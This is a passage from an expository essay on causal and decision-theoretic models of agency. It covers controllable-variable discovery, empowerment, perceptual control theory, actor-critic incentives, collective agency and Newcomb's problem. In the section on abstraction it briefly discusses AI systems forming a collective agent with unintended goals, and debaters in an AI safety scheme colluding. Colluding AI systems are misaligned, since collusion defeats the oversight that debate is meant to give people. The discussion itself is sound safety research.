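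The scores somewhat overstate IBD's advantage over methods that rely on passive data. Liu and colleagues set those methods to select exactly as many variables as there were real readings, so every distractor selected took the place of a real reading. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, two of the six variables selected by one such method were distractors, and it scored 28, while IBD scored 929. Some of that gap is presumably due to the two missing readings.

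A further experiment is more convincing because it tests the masks directly. Liu and colleagues added 12 distractors that shared a hidden cause with the agent's actions. Selection by mutual information accepted 8.5 of the 12 on average, while IBD accepted almost none. Across these experiments, though, false discoveries made up 8.7% of the readings IBD accepted, above the intended 5%, probably because the readings were not independent of each other. A stricter correction eliminated the false discoveries and reduced the share of real readings found only from 97.5% to 95.4%.

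### What the procedure assumes

IBD rests on four assumptions, including these three. First, each reading depends either entirely on the actions or not at all. Violating this assumption matters little in practice, since IBD reliably detected readings when only about 5% of their variation came from the actions. Second, the agent must be free to replace its usual actions with random ones, which is easy in a simulation but dangerous in a car. Third, the causal structure must stay the same during the experiment.

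The fourth assumption, *faithfulness*, is that if an action affects a reading, the effect shows up in the reading's distribution. Suppose that flipping either of two switches turns a light on or off. The agent controls one switch, and someone else sets the other by tossing a coin at every step. Whatever the agent does, the light is on half the time. The agent's switch affects the light at every step, but no test on the light alone can detect the effect.

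### Exogenous variables can still matter

Variables that an agent's actions don't affect are *exogenous*. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives conditions under which a task splits into an exogenous part, with its own rewards, and a part the agent can affect. Learning from the second part alone can be faster. For example, if rain reduces an ice cream seller's sales equally everywhere, the seller will find the best spot sooner by correcting for the weather.

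But removing everything exogenous from an agent's observations can make the agent perform worse. For example, a mask that kept only reachable variables would remove the smell that helps the mouse find the cheese. This problem doesn't arise in Liu and colleagues' tasks, because their distractors are unrelated to the reward. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), which learns separately controllable variables from images, acknowledges that an agent may also need to identify variables it can't control.

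Other agents are hard to classify. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) treats the other vehicles on a road as noncontrollable, but notes that they change direction to avoid a car that moves into their lane. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, their positions are therefore within that car's sphere of influence. An analyst who took "noncontrollable" literally could overlook the car's incentive to force other vehicles out of its way.

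### Contingency awareness

*Contingency awareness* is an agent's recognition that it controls some of what it observes. In the video game Freeway, for example, the player controls a chicken crossing a road but not the cars. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a network to take two successive frames of a game and predict which action the agent had taken between them. The network learned how much weight to give each region of the screen. The regions with the most weight usually showed the player's character, because its movement reveals the action.

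Choi and colleagues then gave the agent a bonus for moving the character to places it had rarely visited. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare, this raised a standard algorithm's score from 13 to 6,635.

The score shows that the regions are useful for exploration, but not that the agent always controls them. A hidden common cause can mislead a network that guesses actions, just as it misleads selection by mutual information. For example, an observer could perfectly guess the smell-following mouse's direction from where the cheese is. In *Did I do that?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) replace the guessing with a counterfactual measure of blame, on the grounds that people decide what they controlled by assigning blame to their actions. In their tests, this substantially improved exploration.

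### Empowerment

A mask gives a yes or no for each reading. *Empowerment* instead measures how much influence an agent could have over what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the most information that the later observation S could carry about the action A:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability of each action, and I is mutual information. To calculate empowerment correctly, a researcher must either intervene on the actions or rule out common causes and any influence of S on A. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. For example, an agent that can stay put or move in four directions in a maze has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of empowerment over one step in an open space, and 1 bit in a dead end.

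The mouse that can't smell has 0.19 bits of empowerment if it observes only its position, 0.12 if it observes only whether it eats, and none if it observes only the cheese's location. If it observes all three, it has 0.19 bits, and this total doesn't show which of them it influences. Liu and colleagues criticise empowerment for this reason. Calculating empowerment separately for each variable solves this problem, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a sensor that selects which parts of the state count.

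Empowerment can also reveal the agent's influence on the light with two switches. An agent that sees only the light has no empowerment, but one that also knows how the other switch is set has 1 bit. More generally, Salge and colleagues report that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

The maximum in the formula is taken over every way the agent could act, not just the way it does act, so a mouse that always goes right has as much empowerment as one that explores in the same situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) accordingly treats the policy that achieves the maximum as a way to score a situation, not as a prediction of behaviour.

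An agent may also be wrong about its influence. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the environment works, from subjective empowerment, which depends on the agent's beliefs. If the mouse thinks the floor is dry, its subjective empowerment over its position is 1 bit, but its objective empowerment is still 0.19 bits.

### When something else cancels the effect

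Random actions can also fail to reveal an effect because another system counteracts it. Suppose that each kilowatt of heating makes a room 5°C warmer than the air outside, and that a thermostat with a setting of 20°C supplies 6 kW for every degree by which the room falls short. Solving the two equations together gives these steady temperatures:

| Outside temperature | Portable heater | Thermostat's heater | Room temperature |
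|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | Off | 1.94 kW | 19.68°C |
| 10°C | 1 kW | 0.97 kW | 19.84°C |
| 0°C | Off | 3.87 kW | 19.35°C |

When a guest switches on a 1 kW portable heater, the room warms by only 0.16°C, because the thermostat cuts the main heating by almost as much as the heater adds. If the thermostat did not respond, the room would warm by 5°C. A guest who switched the heater on and off at random and checked an ordinary thermometer might well conclude that it had no effect on the room's temperature.

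Kennaway argues that control systems in general violate faithfulness in this way. He adds that placing a candle next to a thermostat can make the rest of the room colder.

### The disturbance test

*Perceptual control theory*, which William Powers developed to explain the behaviour of living things, uses this kind of cancellation as evidence of control. Its central claim is that organisms act to keep their perceptions at preferred values. To find out which variable a system is holding steady, an experimenter pushes on a candidate variable and works out how far it would move if nothing resisted. If it moves much less than that, and something else changes to oppose the push, the system is probably controlling it.

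In the thermostat example, a 10°C fall in the outside temperature should cool the room by 10°C if the heater's output stays the same. The room cools by only 0.32°C because the heater's output doubles. The disturbance test therefore identifies the room's temperature as the variable the thermostat holds steady, although the thermostat sets the heater's output. The test can still point indirectly to the variable a system sets, because that variable has to change to cancel the disturbance.

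*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) showed how finding the variable an agent controls differs from finding the variables its actions reach. People used a single handle to move four cursors on a screen, while a separate random disturbance pushed each cursor up and down. Powers asked them to choose one cursor and hold it steady. The handle affected all four equally, so a procedure like IBD should mark all four as reachable. Only the chosen cursor moved much less than expected from the combined movements of the handle and that cursor's disturbance. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the others made no difference.

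A candidate variable can combine several readings. Some people kept two cursors level with each other while both drifted up and down. An experimenter who tested each cursor separately would have missed that they were controlling the relation between the two. Powers counted 16 features of the display that a person could hold steady, though only one at a time, because the handle moves in only one dimension.

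The disturbance must also be small enough for the system to counteract. If the thermostat's heater can supply at most 5 kW and the outside temperature falls to −10°C, the room will settle at about 15°C, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that nothing was controlling its temperature. Kennaway warns that even when the test succeeds, the system may be sensing something closely related to the variable the experimenter measured, such as the temperature of the thermostat's own casing.

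People who only watch someone act are poor at working out what that person is holding steady. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a video of two people pulling on opposite ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands, each with a pen that drew on a whiteboard. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked this out, and many thought the person was drawing something, such as a kangaroo. In a second study, 13% of those who had not seen the demonstration before gave the right answer.

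Willett and colleagues also built a computer model that moved its pen only to keep the knot over the dot. Its movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. But a person trying to mirror their partner's movements would have drawn almost the same lines, because the knot stays still only when the two pens move in opposite directions by equal amounts. Pushing the knot with a finger would distinguish the two explanations, since only someone trying to hold the knot in place would move their pen in response.

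## Deciding how many agents the decisions belong to

When a model has several decisions, the modeller has to work out which of them belong to the same agent. In the patio example, poisoning the tree and building the patio are both Alice's decisions, while calling the tree doctor is Bob's. Each decision serves the utilities of the agent that makes it, so grouping decisions wrongly misrepresents what the agent is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms. A standard design in reinforcement learning illustrates this, and also shows why the same system can reasonably count as two agents or as one.

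### An actor and its critic

In an *actor-critic* algorithm, the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose the action with the highest prediction. Suppose such a system steers the mouse on the ice. The direction the actor chooses (A) affects the mouse's position (the state, S), which affects whether it gets the cheese (the reward, R). The critic makes two predictions (Q), one for each direction. The actor's utility (Y) is the prediction for the direction it takes. The critic's utility (W) is −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when that prediction is accurate.

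With the original ice and cheese, an accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, and the actor goes right. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, the critic learns to reverse its predictions and the actor goes left. But if the experimenter also freezes the critic's predictions at their original values, the actor keeps going right, because its choice depends only on those predictions. There is therefore an arrow from the ice to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the ice to the actor's rule.

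The graph has one terminal edge from Y's mechanism to the actor's rule and another from W's mechanism to the critic's rule. No chain of terminal edges connects the two pairs, so the procedure finds two agents.

### The incentive that disappears

A modeller might instead treat the actor as part of the environment, since it only follows the critic's advice. In the resulting diagram, the critic's prediction is the only decision, the prediction's accuracy is the only utility, and the actor's choice is a chance variable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis, and Kenton and colleagues use it as an example of what their procedure can prevent.

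The only path from Q to W goes through Y. There is no arrow from Q to A because the actor learned from the critic in earlier rounds, so the critic's rule influences the actor's rule. By the criterion in *Agent Incentives*, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive only on variables that lie on a path from its decision to its utility. The state and the reward aren't on the path from Q to W, so the diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. But the system steers the mouse towards the cheese, and if the cheese moves, it learns to steer the mouse to the new place.

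The diagram describes the critic reasonably well, since a critic that predicts the cheese correctly gains nothing from more of it. The mistake is to treat the critic's incentives as those of the whole system.

Drawing both agents prevents this mistake but doesn't recover the missing incentive. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, which depends on the actor's choice but not on where the mouse ends up. Applying the single-agent criterion to the actor and the critic in turn would still reveal no incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues respond that the criterion doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, and that a suitable one would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. Hammond and colleagues also left the extension to several agents for future work.

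The incentive reappears in a coarser diagram that keeps only A, S and R. Leaving out the critic turns the chain from the ice to the critic's rule to the actor's rule into a direct arrow from the ice to the actor's rule, just as happened when the modeller left out the gambler's first round. The action is now a decision, the reward is its utility, and the state lies on the path between them.

| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Incentive to influence the state |
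|---|---|---|---|
| Critic only | Q | W | None, which is wrong |
| Actor and critic | A and Q | Y and W | Single-agent criterion doesn't apply |
| One combined agent | A | R | Yes |

### When a simpler model is a valid abstraction

Kenton and colleagues say that the coarser diagram is accurate but don't give a general argument for it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually, so they want a test for when a group counts as one agent.

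They start by separating what an agent wants from how it reasons. A utility is a function of the model's variables, not a variable itself, so one agent can want more bicycles and another fewer without the model needing two utility variables that are linked by definition. A *rationality relation* lists, for every way the rest of the system might behave, the decision rules that an agent with a given utility could adopt. In the most common version, *best response*, these are the rules that maximise expected utility while everything else stays fixed. A variable is an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if its rule is on the list however the rest of the system behaves.

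By this definition, anything is an agent if it is given a constant utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A rock fails this requirement, but some things whose rules vary without a purpose meet it. For example, if the technician's checklist makes the ice respond to the cheese, the mouse's position is a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, although it would fail Kenton and colleagues' purpose test.

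The next step is to compare a detailed model with a simpler one. The modeller states which detailed variables correspond to each variable in the simpler model, and how to translate their values and mechanisms. Some detailed variables may have no counterpart. The simpler model is a valid *causal abstraction* if two procedures always give the same result:

- Intervene on the mechanisms in the detailed model, let the agents adapt, and translate the outcome.
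- Translate the intervention, make it in the simpler model, and let that model's agents adapt.

The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, every mechanism setting in the simpler model corresponds to something an experimenter could do in the detailed one.

For the actor-critic system, let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the chances that the mouse ends up on the right after heading right and left, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be the chances of finding cheese on the right and on the left. An accurate critic predicts *s*₁*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*r*₀ for going right, and the same expression with *s*₀ for going left. The prediction for right is at least as high whenever

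(*s*₁ − *s*₀)(*r*₁ − *r*₀) ≥ 0.

In the original setup this product is the mouse's advantage of 0.4, so the actor goes right. A single agent that maximised reward directly would use the same rule. The two models agree no matter how the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser diagram is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both directions, but the critic's utility doesn't guarantee this because it depends only on the prediction for the direction the actor takes. Suppose the cheese moves to the left, so that the reward is now 0.30 for going right and 0.70 for going left. If the critic predicts 0.30 for right and 0 for left, the actor has no reason to turn left, and the critic can't improve its score while the actor goes right. Together they get less than half the reward they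 could. The combined system therefore counts as a reward-maximising agent only if something keeps the critic accurate about actions the actor doesn't usually take, such as occasionally trying both directions.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether groups can be agents. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Manuel Velasquez holds an opposing view, that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. The abstraction test can be applied without settling this disagreement, because it checks only whether treating a group as an agent predicts what the group will do. That is enough for an analysis of incentives but probably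 not for deciding whom to blame.

### Ruling out agents at a higher level

A group might seem to acquire goals simply because someone describes it more coarsely. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a proposition that limits this. It says that a variable in a strong abstraction is not a non-trivial agent if:

- the translation never merges different values of that variable's direct causes, and
- the detailed mechanisms behind the variable are independent, meaning that they stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

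Combining parts that never adapt doesn't produce an adaptive whole. The condition about merging values is needed because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. If a model recorded that the mouse smelled cheese but not on which side, a mouse that always follows the smell would appear to change its rule whenever the cheese changed sides.

The proof also holds only if the simpler model keeps everything that the parts respond to, and the two conditions don't ensure this. Suppose the actor is a fixed device that always reads and follows the critic's advice. The actor's rule never changes, so its mechanism is independent. If the modeller leaves out the critic, the action has no direct causes left in the model whose values could be merged, so both conditions hold. But the action still adapts to changes in the ice and the cheese because the critic does, so the simpler model contains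 a non-trivial agent.

One application Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind is *debate*, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge who is right. The method could fail if the debaters colluded, so a proof that they don't form a collective agent would be reassuring. This proposition can't provide that proof for debaters that are still learning, because it covers only parts that don't adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of such a result and say that a fuller theory is needed.

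### Countries as agents

People often talk as if a country wants something, although its citizens disagree. Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this is a good approximation, and whether the answer depends on how the country votes. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is their own country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. They then lowered *a* for individual citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

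The countries used one of three voting methods:

- In *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it in their interest to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
- In *median voting*, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels.
- In *random dictator* voting, one citizen picked at random decides.

The simpler model has only five agents, one for each country. Each country has a utility of the same form as a citizen's, and in equilibrium it pollutes by α/2 − δ*Q*, where α reflects how much the country gains from polluting and δ reflects how strongly it cuts back when total pollution rises. For the first two voting methods, the experimenters estimated each country's δ by changing preferences only in the other countries and observing its response. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions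 to predict each country's α from the changes to citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels. The table shows average errors summed over the five countries, which can be compared with the total pollution of about 8 under average preferences.

| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Country model compared with baseline |
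|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The good result for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting was guaranteed in principle, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility. This result mainly confirms that the network can learn the translation. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its result looks more informative.

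The low error is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Whatever the five countries do, some set of α values reproduces it exactly, because the modeller can set each α to 2(*q* + δ*Q*). The network could also use changes in every country to calculate each country's α, whereas the definition of an abstraction lets a country's mechanism depend only on its own citizens. A low error therefore shows that someone who knows the intervention can predict the pollution levels, which could also be true of countries that didn't behave like agents. A stricter test would have the network calculate each country's α from that country's own citizens alone.

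The failure of the random dictator model needs a similar qualification. The outcome depends on a draw that the network can't see, so no model with the same inputs could predict it well. After the draw, each country behaves exactly like an agent with the dictator's utility, but that utility can change from one draw to the next. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and it is more useful for showing how to set up such a test than for ranking voting methods.

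### A human and a robot with the same goal

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping fails when two agents share a utility. Their example is an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to help a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The human, who knows their own preferences, and the robot, which watches the human, each make two decisions to try to maximise the same utility. That utility's mechanism has terminal edges to all four decision rules, so the procedure groups the four decisions together and identifies one agent instead of two.

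The experiments work correctly here. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised causal graph is correct, and that the mistake arises only when the algorithm assigns the decisions to agents. The rule that merges the human and the robot also correctly assigns two decisions to one agent when the same person makes both for the same purpose.

The same rule can split one agent into two. If someone picks a sandwich for its taste and a lottery number for luck, and neither choice affects the other's outcome, the procedure counts two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this as a simplification because no experiment could show whether one agent or two made such decisions. The simplification does little harm, since a modeller can analyse the decisions separately.

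Merging agents can do more harm, as Jørgensen and colleagues show with a small game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore rules out an outcome that can happen with two agents, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

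The verdict changes under what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first-mover rationality*, where each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and treating them as one agent is valid. Whether a human and a robot with the same goal amount to a single agent may therefore depend on how well each anticipates the other. A modeller can use this to tell when merging two agents is harmless, but not to decide how to divide the decisions when it isn't.

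### Why memory doesn't settle the number of agents

To decide how many agents the decisions belong to, Kenton and colleagues suggest using *sufficient recall*. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules don't form a loop (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023, *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*). In the assistance game, the human's best first move depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the human's rule. These dependencies form the same kind of loop as between the worker and the firm. An algorithm could take the loop as a sign that it had merged two agents, and separate them.

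But a forgetful individual can produce the same loop. Fox and colleagues describe Bob, who is playing heads or tails against Alice. He has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers it, and he loses if the two don't match. His best choice at each stage depends on what he chooses at the other. The proposed repair would split Bob into two people. It would also miss some teams, because teammates who always tell each other everything can have rules that form no loop.

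Fox and colleagues point out that imperfect recall is common in teams whose members can't communicate fully. Game theorists routinely switch between describing a team and describing one forgetful agent. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents a team as one agent that forgets. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes the opposite, the *multiselves* approach, which treats a forgetful player as a team of separate agents acting for the player. A forgetful person can get stuck like the two agents choosing between 0 and 1. In the multiselves equilibria that Tewolde and colleagues study, each decision only has to be the best reply to the person's other decisions, so the person might choose 0 both times.

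In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the correspondence exact for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and players always know how many moves have passed. Any game between two teams becomes a game between two forgetful players if a single coordinator makes all of each team's decisions. Conversely, any game between two forgetful players becomes a team game if a different teammate handles each situation that a player can distinguish and the teammates split the utility equally. The moves, the information available at each move and the total payoffs are the same in both versions. So this structure doesn't determine the number of agents, and a repair based on recall can't recover it.

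The outcome does depend on whether the decisions can draw on a common plan. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, a player sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and publicly announces a bit, which needn't be the true one. A teammate and an opponent then both guess the original, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the teammates randomise independently, they win at most a quarter of the time, because the opponent learns as much from the announcement as the teammate does. If they secretly flip a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or false, the teammate always guesses correctly, the opponent can only guess at random, and the team wins half the time. To predict how the team will play, a modeller needs to know about the coin, but not whether the team counts as one agent or two.

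### Decisions that pay off only through someone else

The grouping also fails when an agent's decision affects its utility only by changing how others behave. Kenton and colleagues' example of the red and blue agents, mentioned in an earlier section, is one such case, but a café is easier to follow. The café serves either a dark or a light roast, which cost the same, and customers decide whether to come in before they know which they will get that day. Customers prefer the dark roast, and over time they learn which one the café usually serves. The café cares only about its income.

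Today's roast has no effect on today's income, because customers have already come in by the time they taste it. But a policy of serving dark roast does affect income, because customers adapt to it. The path runs from the café's policy to the customers' policy, then to their visits, and then to income.

The procedure can't detect this path, because it tests each rule while holding the others fixed. Suppose an experimenter starts paying the café for every empty table. If the customers' rule stays fixed, neither roast is better for the café, so it has no reason to switch roasts. The experimenter finds no terminal edge and labels both the roast and the income as chance variables. If the customers could adapt, the café might well switch to the light roast to keep customers away.

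Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence and how an algorithm could recognise them. First-mover rationality partly answers these questions, although Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply it to this case. An agent that reasons this way assumes that others will respond to its rule, so by their definition the café is an agent and its income is the utility. However, the modeller can apply the definition only if they already know which other variables the café regards as agents and what it thinks they want, so the definition doesn't provide a method for finding such agents.

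An experimenter could let the customers adapt during the test if it used a payment that only the café cares about, because any change in behavior would have to start with the café. It would be much harder to tell who was responding to whom if the test used something the customers also cared about, such as a new tax on coffee.

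## Choosing between act, decision and policy as the thing controlled

The café's choice of roast on a given day had no effect on that day's income, but its policy of serving one roast or the other did. The same distinction applies to individuals. A hiker who wades across a creek has some policy for dealing with creeks, decides to cross this one, and then moves her legs. Her policy, her decision and her bodily act are different variables, and a modeller could treat any of them as the decision variable. (Philosophers use "decision" for a mental event, but a square node can also represent a policy or an act.) The best policy doesn't always produce the act that looks best in a particular case, so the modeller's choice of variable can change the advice.

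### Why a bodily act may not be an option

Expected utility theory ranks an agent's *options*, the alternatives it chooses between, but doesn't specify what they are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues against the natural answer that they are the acts the agent can perform. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, which would save her a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can.

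Suppose getting across is worth 10 to Jane, being swept away −100, and turning back 0. She thinks she has a 60% chance of getting across. Fording the creek includes reaching the other side, so if that act is the option, its expected utility is 10 and she ought to do it. If the option is trying to ford the creek, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34, and she ought to turn back. The first calculation wrongly leaves out what happens if she fails. The same mistake with the mouse on the ice would be to treat "ending up on the right" as its option, which gives a 0.9 chance of eating, when heading right gives only a 0.70 chance.

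Hedden concludes that an agent must be able to take each of its options and must believe that it can. He adds that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Suppose Jane has a double in the same state of mind, but the current in the double's creek is too strong for her to cross. If options are acts, Jane may be required to ford her creek while her double is required to turn back, even though neither can tell which of the two she is.

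### Options as decisions

Hedden's solution is to treat an agent's options as the decisions it can make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the risk of drowning counts against that decision. Her double can make the same decision but can't carry it out. Hedden argues that on any attractive theory, which decisions people can make depends only on their minds. For example, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would fail.

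This view also handles cases in which the decision itself has bad consequences. Suppose someone wants to skip church and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay at home but not people who oversleep. If most absences are due to oversleeping, staying at home looks fairly safe, but the person would have to decide to stay at home, which does not look safe.

Hedden also applies the view to a puzzle about a professor invited to write an article. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it. He expects to procrastinate if he accepts. If his options include whole courses of action, he seems to be required both to accept and write, and to decline. If his options are only the decisions he can make now, he should decide to decline, because he believes he wouldn't write the article if he accepted. He may still deserve criticism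 for being weak-willed, but not for making the wrong decision.

### The case for external options

The weak point in Hedden's view is the claim that an agent's mind alone determines which decisions it can make. In an example based on an idea of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a demon monitors Jane's brain and will strike her down if she is about to decide to ford the creek. Jane then can't make that decision, although her beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the demon. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone obstructed in this way.

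Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, shows that this exemption is too generous. In Koon's example, someone can invest their savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, and a guardian angel would block only the decision to jump. If the person buys lottery tickets, it still seems fair to criticise them for not investing. Hedden later limited the exemption to cases in which the demon blocks the option that looks best. To test this narrower version, Koon replaces the angel with an imp who blocks investing. Jumping into the woodchipper instead of buying the tickets would still be a serious failure of rationality.

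Koon also argues more generally against requiring that agents in the same mental state have the same options. For any agent, there could be another in the same mental state who is about to be hit by an unseen bus. Making a decision takes time, so this duplicate can't make any decisions and has no options. If the requirement held, nobody would ever have any options. Rejecting it removes Hedden's main reason for restricting options to decisions.

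Koon instead proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements that the agent consciously controls over a short interval. For a person, these are mostly movements of individual muscles, but also uses of mental faculties. The combinations are mutually exclusive, and there is only one way to list them. Koon admits that the list would be enormously long, but argues that a complete list of decisions would be too.

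The argument from duplicates works against Hedden's strict requirement, but it doesn't show that movements are the right things to rank. Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020) considers someone who thinks there is a small chance that they have just become paralysed. Raising an arm is incompatible with paralysis. If it counts as an option, its expected utility leaves out the possibility of paralysis, and it may look better than keeping still for that reason alone. But not wanting to be paralysed is no reason to raise an arm. Jane's problem with the creek therefore arises even for moving a single muscle.

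### Schwarz's alternative

Schwarz thinks that Hedden is nearly right, but that ordinary descriptions of decisions don't work as options. In an example he takes from Richard Jeffrey, a marksman makes fine adjustments to his posture and so chooses between thousands of configurations of his joints. The description "he decides to shoot at the target" is too coarse to distinguish between them. "He decides to apply exactly these torques" is precise enough, but the marksman has no idea which torques he is choosing, so he wouldn't be irrational if he failed to win a prize offered for deciding on a particular set.

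Jeffrey answered that an option can be a gamble. For a robot that sends the motor command for moving left, the gamble might be an 80% chance of going left and a 20% chance of not moving. Schwarz asks how the robot is supposed to know that this gamble is available. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, the chances might change to 50% each, and that change needs an explanation.

He suggests giving each motor command a tag in the robot's probability model. The tag doesn't describe the command or its effects. The robot learns from experience what usually follows each tag and under what conditions, and these conditional probabilities determine which gambles it has. On this view, humans have internal *control states* that turn beliefs and desires into behaviour, and their options are tags for these states. When people choose, they become certain of the tag, but not of anything they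 will do as a result.

These tags aren't ways the world might be, so they are odd things to have probabilities about. Schwarz replies that decision theory needs only objects with probabilities, whatever we call them. Demons are a harder problem for his view, because an agent may have a tag for a control state that a demon would prevent. Schwarz deals with this by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. This restriction is close to Hedden's exemption, and Koon's imp seems to count against it too.

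Schwarz's view is still the most convenient of the three for a causal model. The mouse's D can stand for whatever its brain sets, and the arrow from D to X can represent what usually happens next. Schwarz adds that an ordinary description, such as "eat a berry from the bush", is usually harmless when failure is unlikely. Although the difference between acts and decisions then has little effect on the advice, choosing policies instead of acts can change it a lot, even if the agent never fails to do what it decides.

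### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

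Suppose first that the agent controls its act. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so an intervention on the act doesn't change what they contain. If the opaque box is full with probability q, the expected winnings are:

- one-boxing: $1,000,000 × q
- two-boxing: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

Now suppose that the agent controls its policy, and that the predictor bases her prediction on that policy. An intervention on the policy then changes the prediction as well:

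- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing is better by $979,000, and it is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

### Decision theories on a mechanised graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use Newcomb's problem to compare three theories of rational choice. Their graph has variables for the act (D), the prediction (P) and the winnings (U), along with the mechanism variables from earlier sections. The agent's decision rule, here called R, has an arrow to D and another to the mechanism of P, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent she is facing. With a single decision, the rule is the agent's whole policy. The theories differ in which variable they use and what they do with it:

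- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) conditions on the act: E[U | D = d, observations]. The act is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction, so the agent one-boxes. The expected winnings are again $990,000 and $11,000.
- *Causal decision theory* (CDT) intervenes on the act: E[U | do(D = d), observations]. This cuts the arrow from R to D. The act no longer carries any information about the prediction, and the agent two-boxes.
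- *Functional decision theory* (FDT) intervenes on the rule: E[U | do(R = r)]. This affects the winnings through both the act and the prediction, and the agent one-boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed the third theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. To illustrate how this differs from EDT, they imagine a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the standard version of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't respond to how the agent makes decisions.

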